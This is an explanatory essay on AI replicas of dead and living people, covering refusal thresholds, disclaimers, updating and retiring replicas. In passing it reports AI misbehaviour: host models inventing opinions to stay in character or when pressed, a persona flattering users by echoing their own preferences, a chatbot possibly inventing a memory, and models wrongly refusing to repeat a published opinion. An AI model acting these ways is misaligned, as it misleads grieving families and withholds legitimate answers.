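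*New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes how an early version of the system, built with the survivor Pinchas Gutter, declined to answer questions. The software used the words in a question to predict which words a good answer would contain, then ranked Gutter's recordings by how well they matched. If its confidence in the best match fell below a threshold, it played a clip in which he asked for the question again or changed the subject. The team had recorded several of these clips in advance, so even the refusals were in Gutter's own words. They used training questions to set the threshold, balancing the risk of playing unsuitable answers against the risk of blocking suitable ones. They reasoned that giving no answer is usually better than giving a wrong one.

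Gutter's recordings could answer 95% of the questions that visitors asked, but the software gave a suitable answer only a little over two-thirds of the time. Out of 100 questions, about 5 had no suitable recording and up to 28 more had one that the software didn't play, so most of its failures were search failures. A replica that says "Margaret never wrote about this" whenever a search finds nothing could be wrong just as often, which is why the answers above begin with "I can't find anything".

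Another project, at New York's Museum of Jewish Heritage, lets school classes question ten survivors online. In its teacher's guide, *Survivor Stories* (2025), the museum warns that "There will not be an answer for every question" and suggests rewording the question or asking another survivor.

The wording of a recorded refusal can also mislead. Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz, gave an interview for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) reports that when the system has no relevant clip, it plays one in which Kor asks the visitor to rephrase the question or says she has no comment. "Please rephrase" suggests that an answer exists, and "no comment" suggests that she has a view she is withholding. Neither is true if nobody ever asked her the question. A text replica can avoid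 this by stating that its search found no answer, instead of writing a refusal in the person's voice.

Kor was known for forgiving the Nazis, which upset some other survivors. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether an AI version of her should comment on the Rwandan genocide or the war in Ukraine, and warn that this would put words in her mouth. In the document of forgiveness she signed at Auschwitz in 1995, she wrote, "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis." She was speaking for herself about what the Nazis had done to her, so the document is weak evidence of what she would have said to survivors in Rwanda.

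Sometimes there is somebody better to ask. Axios' *Holocaust museum adding Rwandan genocide to AI interactives* (2025) reports that the Illinois Holocaust Museum has added an interactive interview with Kizito Kalima, a Tutsi survivor of the Rwandan genocide. Visitors with questions about Rwanda can ask him. Similarly, a family replica can suggest that the grandchild ask Ruth, or a colleague who taught in the next classroom.

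### How sure is sure enough

Testimony systems never extrapolate, but Margaret allowed her program to guess at her views for her grandchildren. An operator with permission like hers needs a rule for when a guess is worth making.

Suppose a correct guess is worth *b*, a wrong one costs *h*, and declining counts as zero. If the guess has probability *p* of being right, its average value is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*. This is above zero when

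*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

Suppose a grandchild is planning a family evening and asks whether Margaret would have enjoyed a certain film. A good guess makes the evening a little nicer and a bad one makes it a little duller, so *b* = 1 and *h* = 1. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

Margaret's instructions rule out voting advice at any probability, so the election case uses another invented person, Tom, a retired union official who let his replica discuss politics with anyone. A local reporter asks the replica which candidate Tom would have backed this year. A correct answer would be mildly interesting, but a wrong one could sway former colleagues who trusted him and attach his name to someone he would have opposed. If the operator sets *b* = 1 and *h* = 9, the threshold is 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%.

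A guess that is 70% likely to be right is therefore worth making about the film, where its average value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but not about the endorsement, where it is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0.

Only the ratio of *h* to *b* matters, and setting it is a matter of judgement. A ratio of nine means that nine correct endorsements are needed to make up for one wrong one. Tom could have chosen the ratio himself when he gave permission.

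Declining to answer can do harm. Shi and DiFranzo quote defenders of the Zhang personas who argued that restricting them would deprive families with little money of help. A 2024 report listed admissions packages linked to Zhang's service at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan. A mourner who asks a grandfather's replica for advice and gets only "I can't answer that" may also feel worse than before.

A persona can decline to answer and still be useful. One guide to the Zhang persona recommended that it ask questions before suggesting any degree courses, starting with the student's budget, preferred location and unacceptable risks. The family would then check the options against official admissions sources. This gives the student some help without relying on the persona to pick a course.

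If declining is worth *d*, the threshold becomes (*h* + *d*) / (*b* + *h*):

| What declining is worth | Film | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the user goes away upset) | 40% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.4 (the user gets a helpful related passage) | 70% | 94% |

The replica should be surer before it guesses when the alternative to guessing is better. A better alternative raises the film threshold much more than the endorsement threshold, because the endorsement threshold comes mostly from the harm a wrong guess would do.

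### Why average accuracy isn't enough

The formula uses the probability that this particular guess is right. But an operator who has run a temporal holdout will usually have the average accuracy over many questions, which can be quite different.

Suppose Tom's replica gets 70 out of 100 test questions right. Most people with his background agree on 60 of the questions, and the replica gets 51 of those right, or 85%. The other 40 divide people like him, and it gets 19 right, or 47.5%. The replica's 70% average is above the 50% threshold for recommending a film, but its accuracy on films that divide people like Tom is below it. Even where most of them agree, its accuracy is below the 90% needed for an endorsement.

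The operator should sort the test questions into types and judge how reliable a new answer is by the success rate for that type of question. Asking the host model how sure it is, or checking whether it repeats its answer, can't replace this, because a model can be consistently wrong about someone.

Showing that a replica meets a high threshold also takes a lot of evidence. A replica that is right exactly 90% of the time would get 29 questions in a row right about 5% of the time. So even 29 correct predictions out of 29 would only just be convincing evidence that its true rate is above 90%, and the questions would all have to be similar. Hardly anyone leaves behind 29 late political endorsements to test against, so at *h* = 9 most replicas should decline.

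### The host model's readiness to guess

A threshold has no effect if the host model answers anyway. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In its September 2026 ranking, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got only 67% of the questions right. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

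The test rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, so the scoring matches the film case, with *b* = 1 and *h* = 1. A model tuned to do well on the test would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, which is far too low a threshold for Tom's endorsement.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model a good choice either. In the same ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

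These figures are only indirect evidence about opinions. The answer to a factual question may have appeared in the model's training data, and the model may have learned to recognise when it didn't. Nobody's training data contains Margaret's view of electric cars, yet almost any answer would sound plausible. The instruction to stay in character adds pressure to guess, because a model that keeps saying "I have no information on that" doesn't sound like a retired teacher. A model can also wrongly decline to answer. If its developer trained it to avoid politics, it might refuse to repeat an opinion that Tom published.

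An operator can measure how often the replica invents opinions by asking it about twenty subjects that the record never mentions. A few should be made up, such as a reading scheme that never existed, because any opinion about them must be invented. The operator should mix in twenty questions that the record does answer, to catch a replica that declines everything.

Taking the decision away from the host model is safer still. In Gutter's system, a separate confidence check determined whether the system answered. A replica's software could similarly search the record first and, if it found nothing relevant, insert a fixed sentence to that effect. The host model would add a guess only if the person's permission and the threshold both allowed one.

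### Speaking as the person or about her

Third-person speech is a kind of label, since "she might have thought" reminds the listener that the speaker is not her. The Boulder study by Manning and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Each participant tried a first-person and a third-person version in random order, and the third-person version introduced itself as something like a family archivist.

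Most people preferred the first person, some strongly. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another participant called the third person "awkward". But one woman found the third-person version closer to her grandmother, who used to talk at her. Another participant found it "less scary" but also "a little inhuman".

People often treated the narrator as the dead person, but nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. This matters to an operator worried about false attribution, because a third-person guess will sometimes sound like the person's own words, and a first-person guess has nothing in its grammar to correct that impression.

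The man who asked his grandfather's simulation for advice was uncomfortable when the narrator introduced itself as his grandfather's representative, because it sounded like a stranger turning up. But when it later described what his grandfather would have said, he went along with it and started calling his grandfather "he". This is only one man's reaction, but it suggests that the narrator should skip the formal introduction and just talk about the person in the third person when it answers.

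The study didn't measure whether participants later believed that the dead person really held the views they heard. A researcher also relayed every message by hand, which took 60 to 90 seconds per reply, so a faster system might feel more like the person in either version.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest a compromise for survivors' testimony, in which the system would use "I" when quoting the survivor and begin anything else with a disclaimer. In their example, Kor's duplicate would say that she was never a *Sonderkommando*, one of the prisoners the Nazis forced to work in the crematoria, before passing on what a named witness had described. This keeps more of the immersion that visitors enjoy, and the example works because the information comes from a real person. For guesses about opinions, the compromise is riskier than Margaret's rule that a guess must never use "I think", because a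 listener who has just heard five genuine sentences beginning with "I" may not notice that the sixth is a guess.

### Whether disclaimers change what people believe

The evidence on disclaimers is thin and not encouraging. Shi and DiFranzo cite three experiments with AI-generated science texts in which the type of disclaimer had no consistent effect on how credible people found the text. They also cite a study in which business professionals struggled to find flaws in AI-generated analyses, even with warnings and incentives.

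Replicas share the problem found in the second result, though neither result is about a dead relative's opinions. Warning people to be careful doesn't give them a way to check an answer. If a program tells a grandchild that an answer "may be inaccurate", she can't use that warning unless the program also shows her the passages behind the guess.

Some disclaimers aren't meant to inform anyone. Shi and DiFranzo describe an advertisement that promised parents individual consultations with Zhang at home, then ended, "I only provide installation services." The disclaimer limited what the seller had to do, but parents had already read that they would be consulting Zhang.

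A useful label identifies whose opinion listeners are hearing. A label such as "this is AI", like the one that opened Chris Pelkey's video, discloses that AI made the face and voice but leaves out who wrote the opinions.

The label should also be part of the sentence, as in "she might have thought", because a banner at the top of the screen is lost when somebody copies the answer into a family group chat.

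An effective label would make wrong guesses less harmful and so lower the threshold. If labelling Tom's endorsement as a guess halved the harm, from 9 to 4.5, the threshold would fall from 90% to 82%. But an operator shouldn't lower the threshold without evidence that the label works. The operator could test it by showing relatives a mixture of quotations and labelled guesses, then asking them a week later which opinions the person had really expressed. If they remember most of the guesses as quotations, the label isn't working.

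### Margaret on AI tutors

A grandchild asks what Margaret would have thought of AI tutors. These answers all go wrong:

| Answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "I think they're marvellous. I always said every child deserved undivided attention." | It invents an opinion in her voice and garbles her notes, which say that a lesson needs the children's attention. |
| "This is only a guess, but Margaret would have been firmly against them." | The label and the certainty contradict each other, and most people will remember "firmly against". |
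| "Margaret preferred not to discuss AI tutors." | It turns a gap in her papers into a choice she never made. |
| "As an AI, I can't know what anyone would think. There are many perspectives on this topic." | It is true, but it holds back what she did write about teaching. |

A better answer would be:

> I can't find anything about AI tutors in Margaret's papers, and she died before ChatGPT came out. In her undated teaching notes, she wrote that a lesson needs every child's undivided attention, and that children learn self-control only if adults trust them with temptation. She might have approved of an AI tutor if it kept each child absorbed, or disapproved if it never left a child alone. Both are guesses, and her notes don't show which is more likely. Would you like to read them?

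This follows her instructions and states that the notes are undated, since the program can't give a year for them. It doesn't choose a side because her notes support both about equally, so neither guess exceeds even the 50% threshold for a film. For a six-year-old, the program could stop after "I can't find anything about AI tutors in Margaret's papers" and offer a story about her classroom.

The grandchild may well reply, "But which one, really?" Host models tend to pick an answer when pressed like this. Asking again adds no evidence, so the program should run the same check and give the same result. It could also suggest asking Ruth, who may remember what her mother said when a computer first arrived in her classroom.

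## Keeping a replica up to date

The answer "I can't find anything about AI tutors in Margaret's papers" could become false if an old friend of hers finds a letter in which she discusses them. A replica's answers can also change when the world changes, the operator installs a new host model, or a relative corrects a reply. Users may not notice, since the name and voice stay the same.

### Three kinds of update

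| Addition | Example for Margaret | Effect on the claim that the answer is hers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Her old school has banned phones | None on what she thought, though her reasons may apply differently |
| Material by the source person | A friend sends the family a letter from 2019 | Can strengthen, correct or overturn the claim |
| Opinions from the system or its operator | The program's guess about AI tutors ends up among its sources | Weakens the claim, because the answer now rests partly on someone else's view |

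An operator can add facts every day without changing Margaret's opinions, as long as the replica keeps the two separate. The replica can accurately say "In 2005 Margaret wanted phones kept out of class, and her old school has since banned them," but "Margaret would be delighted by the ban" is a guess. The operator can also tell it that a grandson has married without giving it an opinion of his wife.

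Only Margaret's own material can change the replica's account of her views. A living person produces new material every week, but after a death, new material is mostly found in other people's houses and may be older than what the family already has. The operator should therefore file each letter by the date she wrote it. Otherwise, a 1990 letter found in 2026 could replace her 2017 view.

A replica can absorb opinions that didn't come from the person, even if nobody decides to add them. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used chatbots for at least a month to simulate someone who had died. Users often corrected replies that felt wrong. One woman told the simulation of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also admitted that she was gradually forgetting his stubborn, stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Her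 corrections could have made the simulation more accurate or merely kinder, and the software had no way to distinguish between the two.

Another woman showed the simulation of her grandmother an old photo. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. If she later told the story to a cousin who was collecting material for the replica, it could be added as her own memory even if the chatbot had invented it. Li and Lan relied on users' accounts of their own memories, so the study can't show how often this happens.

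A new host model can also change the opinions a replica expresses, even if the operator considers the switch routine maintenance. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two replicas whose source people both took part. James Vlahos built Dadbot from about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father, and it answers with prepared text and recordings that stay the same until somebody edits them. Michael Bommer's replica composes new replies, partly with language models from outside companies, so replacing one of those models could change the opinions it expresses as Bommer's, although nobody has learned anything new about him. Bommer agreed to the replica, but Shi and DiFranzo point out that agreement at the start doesn't settle whether it covers later model changes. Before switching, an operator can at least put the same fifty questions to the old and new models and compare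 the answers.

### The Zhang Xuefeng personas

Zhang Xuefeng, the Chinese admissions adviser, died on 24 March 2026. One post about an AI version of him said he had died sixteen days earlier. Some developers wrote instructions for a general model, while others fine-tuned models on transcripts of his broadcasts.

To study these personas, Shi and DiFranzo ran six searches on Xiaohongshu on 6 September and took the first 100 results from each. Removing duplicates and unrelated posts left 115 posts directly about the personas. Three days later, they collected a sample of 932 comments and replies on those posts. They looked for recurring themes and did not try to count how many people held each opinion.

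Some commenters worried that the advice would go out of date. One expected it to be obsolete within "one or two years", and others pointed to changing admissions policies. Another argued that even the living Zhang would have lost his value to the public if he had only repeated last year's advice. But one commenter valued having his perspective preserved, even if it could produce little that was new.

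Outdated advice matters more for Zhang than for Margaret. Her 2005 objection to phones is still interesting as her opinion, but a family that asks Zhang's persona about degrees is about to spend money and several years based on the answer. A persona that is never updated might represent Zhang faithfully and still give that family bad advice.

A developer who had shown off a fine-tuned Zhang model drew criticism that it couldn't keep up with changes in the professions. The developer planned to collect other people's experiences and views, rewrite them in Zhang's style as training material, and continue the fine-tuning. Earlier in the discussion, the developer had suggested web search to address a disputed admission score and called the model "a toy".

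A student can check an admission score that the replica finds through web search. The training plan, however, would rewrite strangers' views in Zhang's style, and a student would have no way to tell them from what he really thought. The developer also couldn't easily remove them after fine-tuning.

One family did much of the updating itself. In a July post, a student's older sibling described buying the current year's admissions plans and three years of past records, which came to nearly 600 scanned pages. The sibling used Codex, a coding agent, to extract course codes, tuition fees and earlier admission scores, and a Zhang-style persona to help weigh the options. The persona contributed a way of thinking, which was to consider the consequences of a wrong choice, look at how ordinary graduates fare, and work backwards from possible jobs. The family then considered the student's interests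 and strongest subjects, along with the physical demands of each occupation, and left the final choice to the student.

The sibling found discrepancies in the extracted data and told another reader to check the tables against the original PDF. So the facts came from current records, the judgement about this student came from relatives, and the persona supplied only general principles. This was a sensible division of labour, and it didn't require pretending that Zhang had read the 2026 admissions plans.

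Shi and DiFranzo conclude that keeping such a persona current puts living people in control of what Zhang appears to recommend. Somebody has to choose which new information matters and how his old principles apply to it. A living adviser who changes a recommendation can explain why, but any explanation for the persona's change has to come from someone else. Users may also control what it recommends. One commenter who had tried a persona found that it repeated the user's own preference in Zhang's style.

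How much control this gives depends on the update. Adding this year's admission score leaves little room to change Zhang's opinions, but deciding that he would now recommend a different profession leaves a lot. The conclusion is strongest for the second kind of update, and it holds even if everyone acts in good faith.

The study can show which concerns people raised and how they argued, but not how common those concerns are. It covers one platform with personalised search results, and for videos the researchers analysed only titles and captions. Seven discussions supplied 591 of the 773 top-level comments. The family's account is a single self-report that omits whether the student got a place. The forecast of "one or two years" also comes from one person, and nobody has measured how quickly the personas' advice gets worse.

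Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a service offering reviewed advice should show, beside each recommendation, the admissions year it applies to, who reviewed it, and any unresolved problems. A change to the model or the source records would trigger another review. But a commenter asked who would keep organising this information without pay, and a free persona may have nobody willing to do it.

### When the person is alive

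A living person can settle questions that Zhang's developers can only guess at. Dana, a hypothetical running coach, has a replica that answers her clients' questions. She can correct the replica, retract one of her own views, or approve one of the replica's guesses, and each of these needs a different kind of entry in the record.

| What happened | What Dana does | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
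| The replica told a client that she recommends ice baths, which she never has | Corrects it | The reply was the replica's error and never her view |
| She recommended stretching before every run until May 2026 | Retracts it | Her old view with an end date, and her new one with its date and reason |
| The replica guessed that she would dislike a new shoe, and she agrees | Approves it | Her view from the day she approved it, with a note that the replica suggested it |

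The note in the last row is useful because people can talk themselves into an opinion that somebody has already announced for them.

Delphi, a company that offers replicas of living people, describes several tools for keeping a replica up to date on a help page from 2025. Owners can read every conversation and revise a reply after the user has received it. The revision becomes training data for the replica, and the user gets the new reply unless the owner unticks a box marked "Notify user". The system also flags questions the replica hasn't answered. If an owner writes to a user directly, a notice tells the user that the message came from the person, not the replica. Delphi recommends revising at least three replies a week.

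These tools would cover most of what Dana needs, and notifying users by default is a good choice. But the form uses the same field, "Improved answer", for every revision. If Dana uses it both for the ice baths she never recommended and for the stretching she did, she will have to record somewhere else which advice was once hers. She also has to revise one reply at a time, though she may have given forty clients the same advice. She can search past conversations for "stretching" and work through the results.

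When Dana changes her mind, the replica should stop giving the old answer, but the operator should keep it, marked with the date she dropped it. If the operator deletes it, a client who followed it in April will seem to have misunderstood her. The operator should also tell the people who may still be relying on the old answer, starting with those who could get hurt. A client with a race next week needs to hear sooner than someone who asked out of curiosity last year.

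Dana may want to delete an embarrassing old view entirely, which seems reasonable for a private replica. But the replica shouldn't then claim that she has always held her present view.

Reviewing replies afterwards is too late for some questions. Dana could have the replica hold any answer about an injury until she approves it. The replica should also show when she last reviewed its answers on a subject. After her death, her family could use that date to see which answers she had checked.

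### Safeguards for each update

The operator can give each version of the replica a number and a date. A version includes the record, the instructions, the added facts and the exact host model. The software saves the version number with each answer. If a grandchild gets a different answer in November from the one she got in March, the operator can find out whether a letter, a fact or a new model caused the change. This is much easier if the operator changes only one part of the replica at a time.

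A replica should store three things separately: the person's own words, later facts, and the replica's conversations and guesses. An answer that begins "Margaret thought" may draw only on her own words. The other two stores can supply context, or a guess that the replica labels as a guess.

Nothing from the third store should go into the record or the training data, or the replica could drift. A living person's corrections are an exception, since she has read and adopted them. A relative's corrections qualify only if the relative can point to something the person wrote.

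Operators also need a rule for when new evidence justifies changing a recorded belief. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergi-PersonaOS*, present software that applies such a rule to AI characters. It separates a character's lasting beliefs from its state in the current scene, so a character can lose his temper once without becoming a bad-tempered person. A possible lasting change goes through these steps:

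1. The system gathers the original events for and against the change. Several summaries of one event count as one piece of evidence.
2. It considers whether the situation, a particular relationship or a failed strategy could explain the behaviour instead.
3. It keeps the old belief, defers the decision, rejects the change, or drafts a revision that covers only the situations in the evidence.
4. It runs copies of the old and revised characters through the same scenes, including some where the revision should make no difference. The copies' answers never count as new evidence.
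5. If the revision passes, it becomes a new version. Later corrections create further versions and leave the history intact.

Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with the boy genius from the television series *Young Sheldon*. They built his initial beliefs from the first season and reviewed them at the end of each of the next six. In the third season, two episodes suggested that he had started to accept restrictions from his family instead of fighting them. Each episode had another possible explanation, such as fear of his mother, so the system limited the revision to times when his family intervened or withdrew its support. In scenes designed to test this change, his score for showing the new behaviour rose from 0.43 to 0.96 out of 1.

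The overall benefit was small. The full system's replies averaged 4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.45 for a version that kept the first-season beliefs throughout. All six reviews ended in a revision, so the demonstration couldn't show whether the system would leave beliefs unchanged when it should. Leaving them unchanged may be the more important skill for a replica of someone who has died. In a short memory test, the system did worst at rejecting events that had never happened, scoring 0.63 out of 1. The invented scarf is an example of the same weakness.

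No human rated the results, and the same underlying model built the character, reviewed the changes and judged the replies. Fu and colleagues say that using the method for real people would require separate research with those people's data, proper authorisation and ethics review. Sheldon's scriptwriters also kept giving him new experiences, whereas Margaret has had none since 2021. Her replica will go on having conversations, and a system designed to learn from experience might treat those conversations as her experiences. An operator who borrowed the method would have to allow only Margaret's own documents as evidence.

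This works only if one named person is responsible for it. That person approves each version, answers complaints and can switch the replica off. For Margaret's replica, that person is her daughter Ruth.

### A box of letters from Margaret's friend

In November 2026, a friend of Margaret's sends Ruth a box of papers. Ruth first asks the friend whether anything in the letters should stay private, because they are about the friend's life too. Then she dates each item and decides what to do with it. She also decides what to do with a memory of her own.

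| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 letter against building more nuclear plants | Add it, but leave the latest view alone | It is new to the family but older than her 2014 and 2017 statements |
| 2019 letter saying she no longer wants new nuclear plants, because they cost too much | Revise her latest view | She retracts the old view and gives a reason |
| 2018 letter admitting that a grandson learned his French well on a phone at her kitchen table | Add it, but keep her 2005 view of phones in class | One child at a kitchen table isn't a classroom |
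| Undated, unsigned page praising a computer reading program | Defer | Nobody knows who wrote it |
| Two loose diary pages | Leave out | Margaret excluded her diaries |
| Ruth's memory that her mother came round to phones in class | Reject as a recorded view | Ruth may add only what she can show her mother wrote, though she can tell the children herself |

The 1990 letter makes it much more likely that Margaret opposed nuclear power before she came to support it. The 2019 letter is harder to handle because it requires deciding how much evidence should overturn a view she had expressed twice.

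Suppose it is settled that Margaret was in favour in 2017, and that there was a 2% chance of her turning against new plants by 2019. If the letter contained only a stray remark against them, Ruth could use the 4.2% slip rate from the earlier calculation. The chance that Margaret had really changed her mind would then be

0.02 × 0.958 / (0.02 × 0.958 + 0.98 × 0.042) = 32%.

An explicit retraction with a reason is much harder to write by accident. If the chance that it misrepresents her is only 0.5%, the same calculation gives an 80% chance that she changed her mind. Starting from a 1% chance of change instead of 2%, the results are 19% for the passing remark and 67% for the retraction. Every input except the slip rate is a guess, but the results show why a clear retraction should probably replace her 2017 view and a passing remark shouldn't.

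Before releasing the new version, Ruth puts twenty old questions to it. The answer on nuclear power should change, and the answers about her marriage and electric cars shouldn't. The new answer reads:

> Margaret argued against new nuclear plants in 1989 and 1990, and for them in 2014 and 2017. In a 2019 letter to a friend, she wrote that she no longer wanted them because they cost too much.

This is accurate even if the 2019 letter was a slip. Ruth records what changed, which host model the program uses, and the date of her approval, then sends a note to the grandchildren who heard the earlier answer. If someone later adds the latest construction costs to the store of facts, the program can mention them, but it can't conclude that Margaret would now be even more opposed.

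### Ending a replica

Margaret asked her family to switch the program off in 2031, ten years after her death. Morris and Brubaker suggest that how long a replica should run depends on its purpose. A replica that helps people through early grief or the settling of an estate might run for a short time, and one that preserves a cultural figure's legacy might run indefinitely. They also recommend an emergency override, in case someone hacks a replica or its creator designed it to harass the living.

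Closing a replica can hurt the people who use it. Morris and Brubaker use "second death" to describe grieving for someone again when a digital version of them disappears. That is a good reason to announce the end date early and to avoid depending on a company that could shut down without warning.

Stopping a replica can mean pausing it to give a mourner a rest, putting someone else in charge of it, exporting its material to save it, or deleting that material. Cancelling a subscription may do none of these. Shi and DiFranzo audited the public pages of 93 memorial, companion and voice-cloning products and found little information about deletion or export for 77 of them. Only 15 clearly offered export. One researcher did most of the coding, and some companies may have better procedures than they publish, but a family choosing a product can't count on that.

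An operator can switch off only the copies it controls. Anyone who has saved the instructions for a free Zhang persona can keep running it after the original developer stops. Relatives who inherit a replica may also not want to use it. According to a German report, Michael Bommer's replica was to belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it and was unsure whether she would use it.

Before Ruth switches off her mother's program, she should export the papers, the index and the version history in formats that other software can open. The grandchildren will then still be able to read her mother's five statements on nuclear power.
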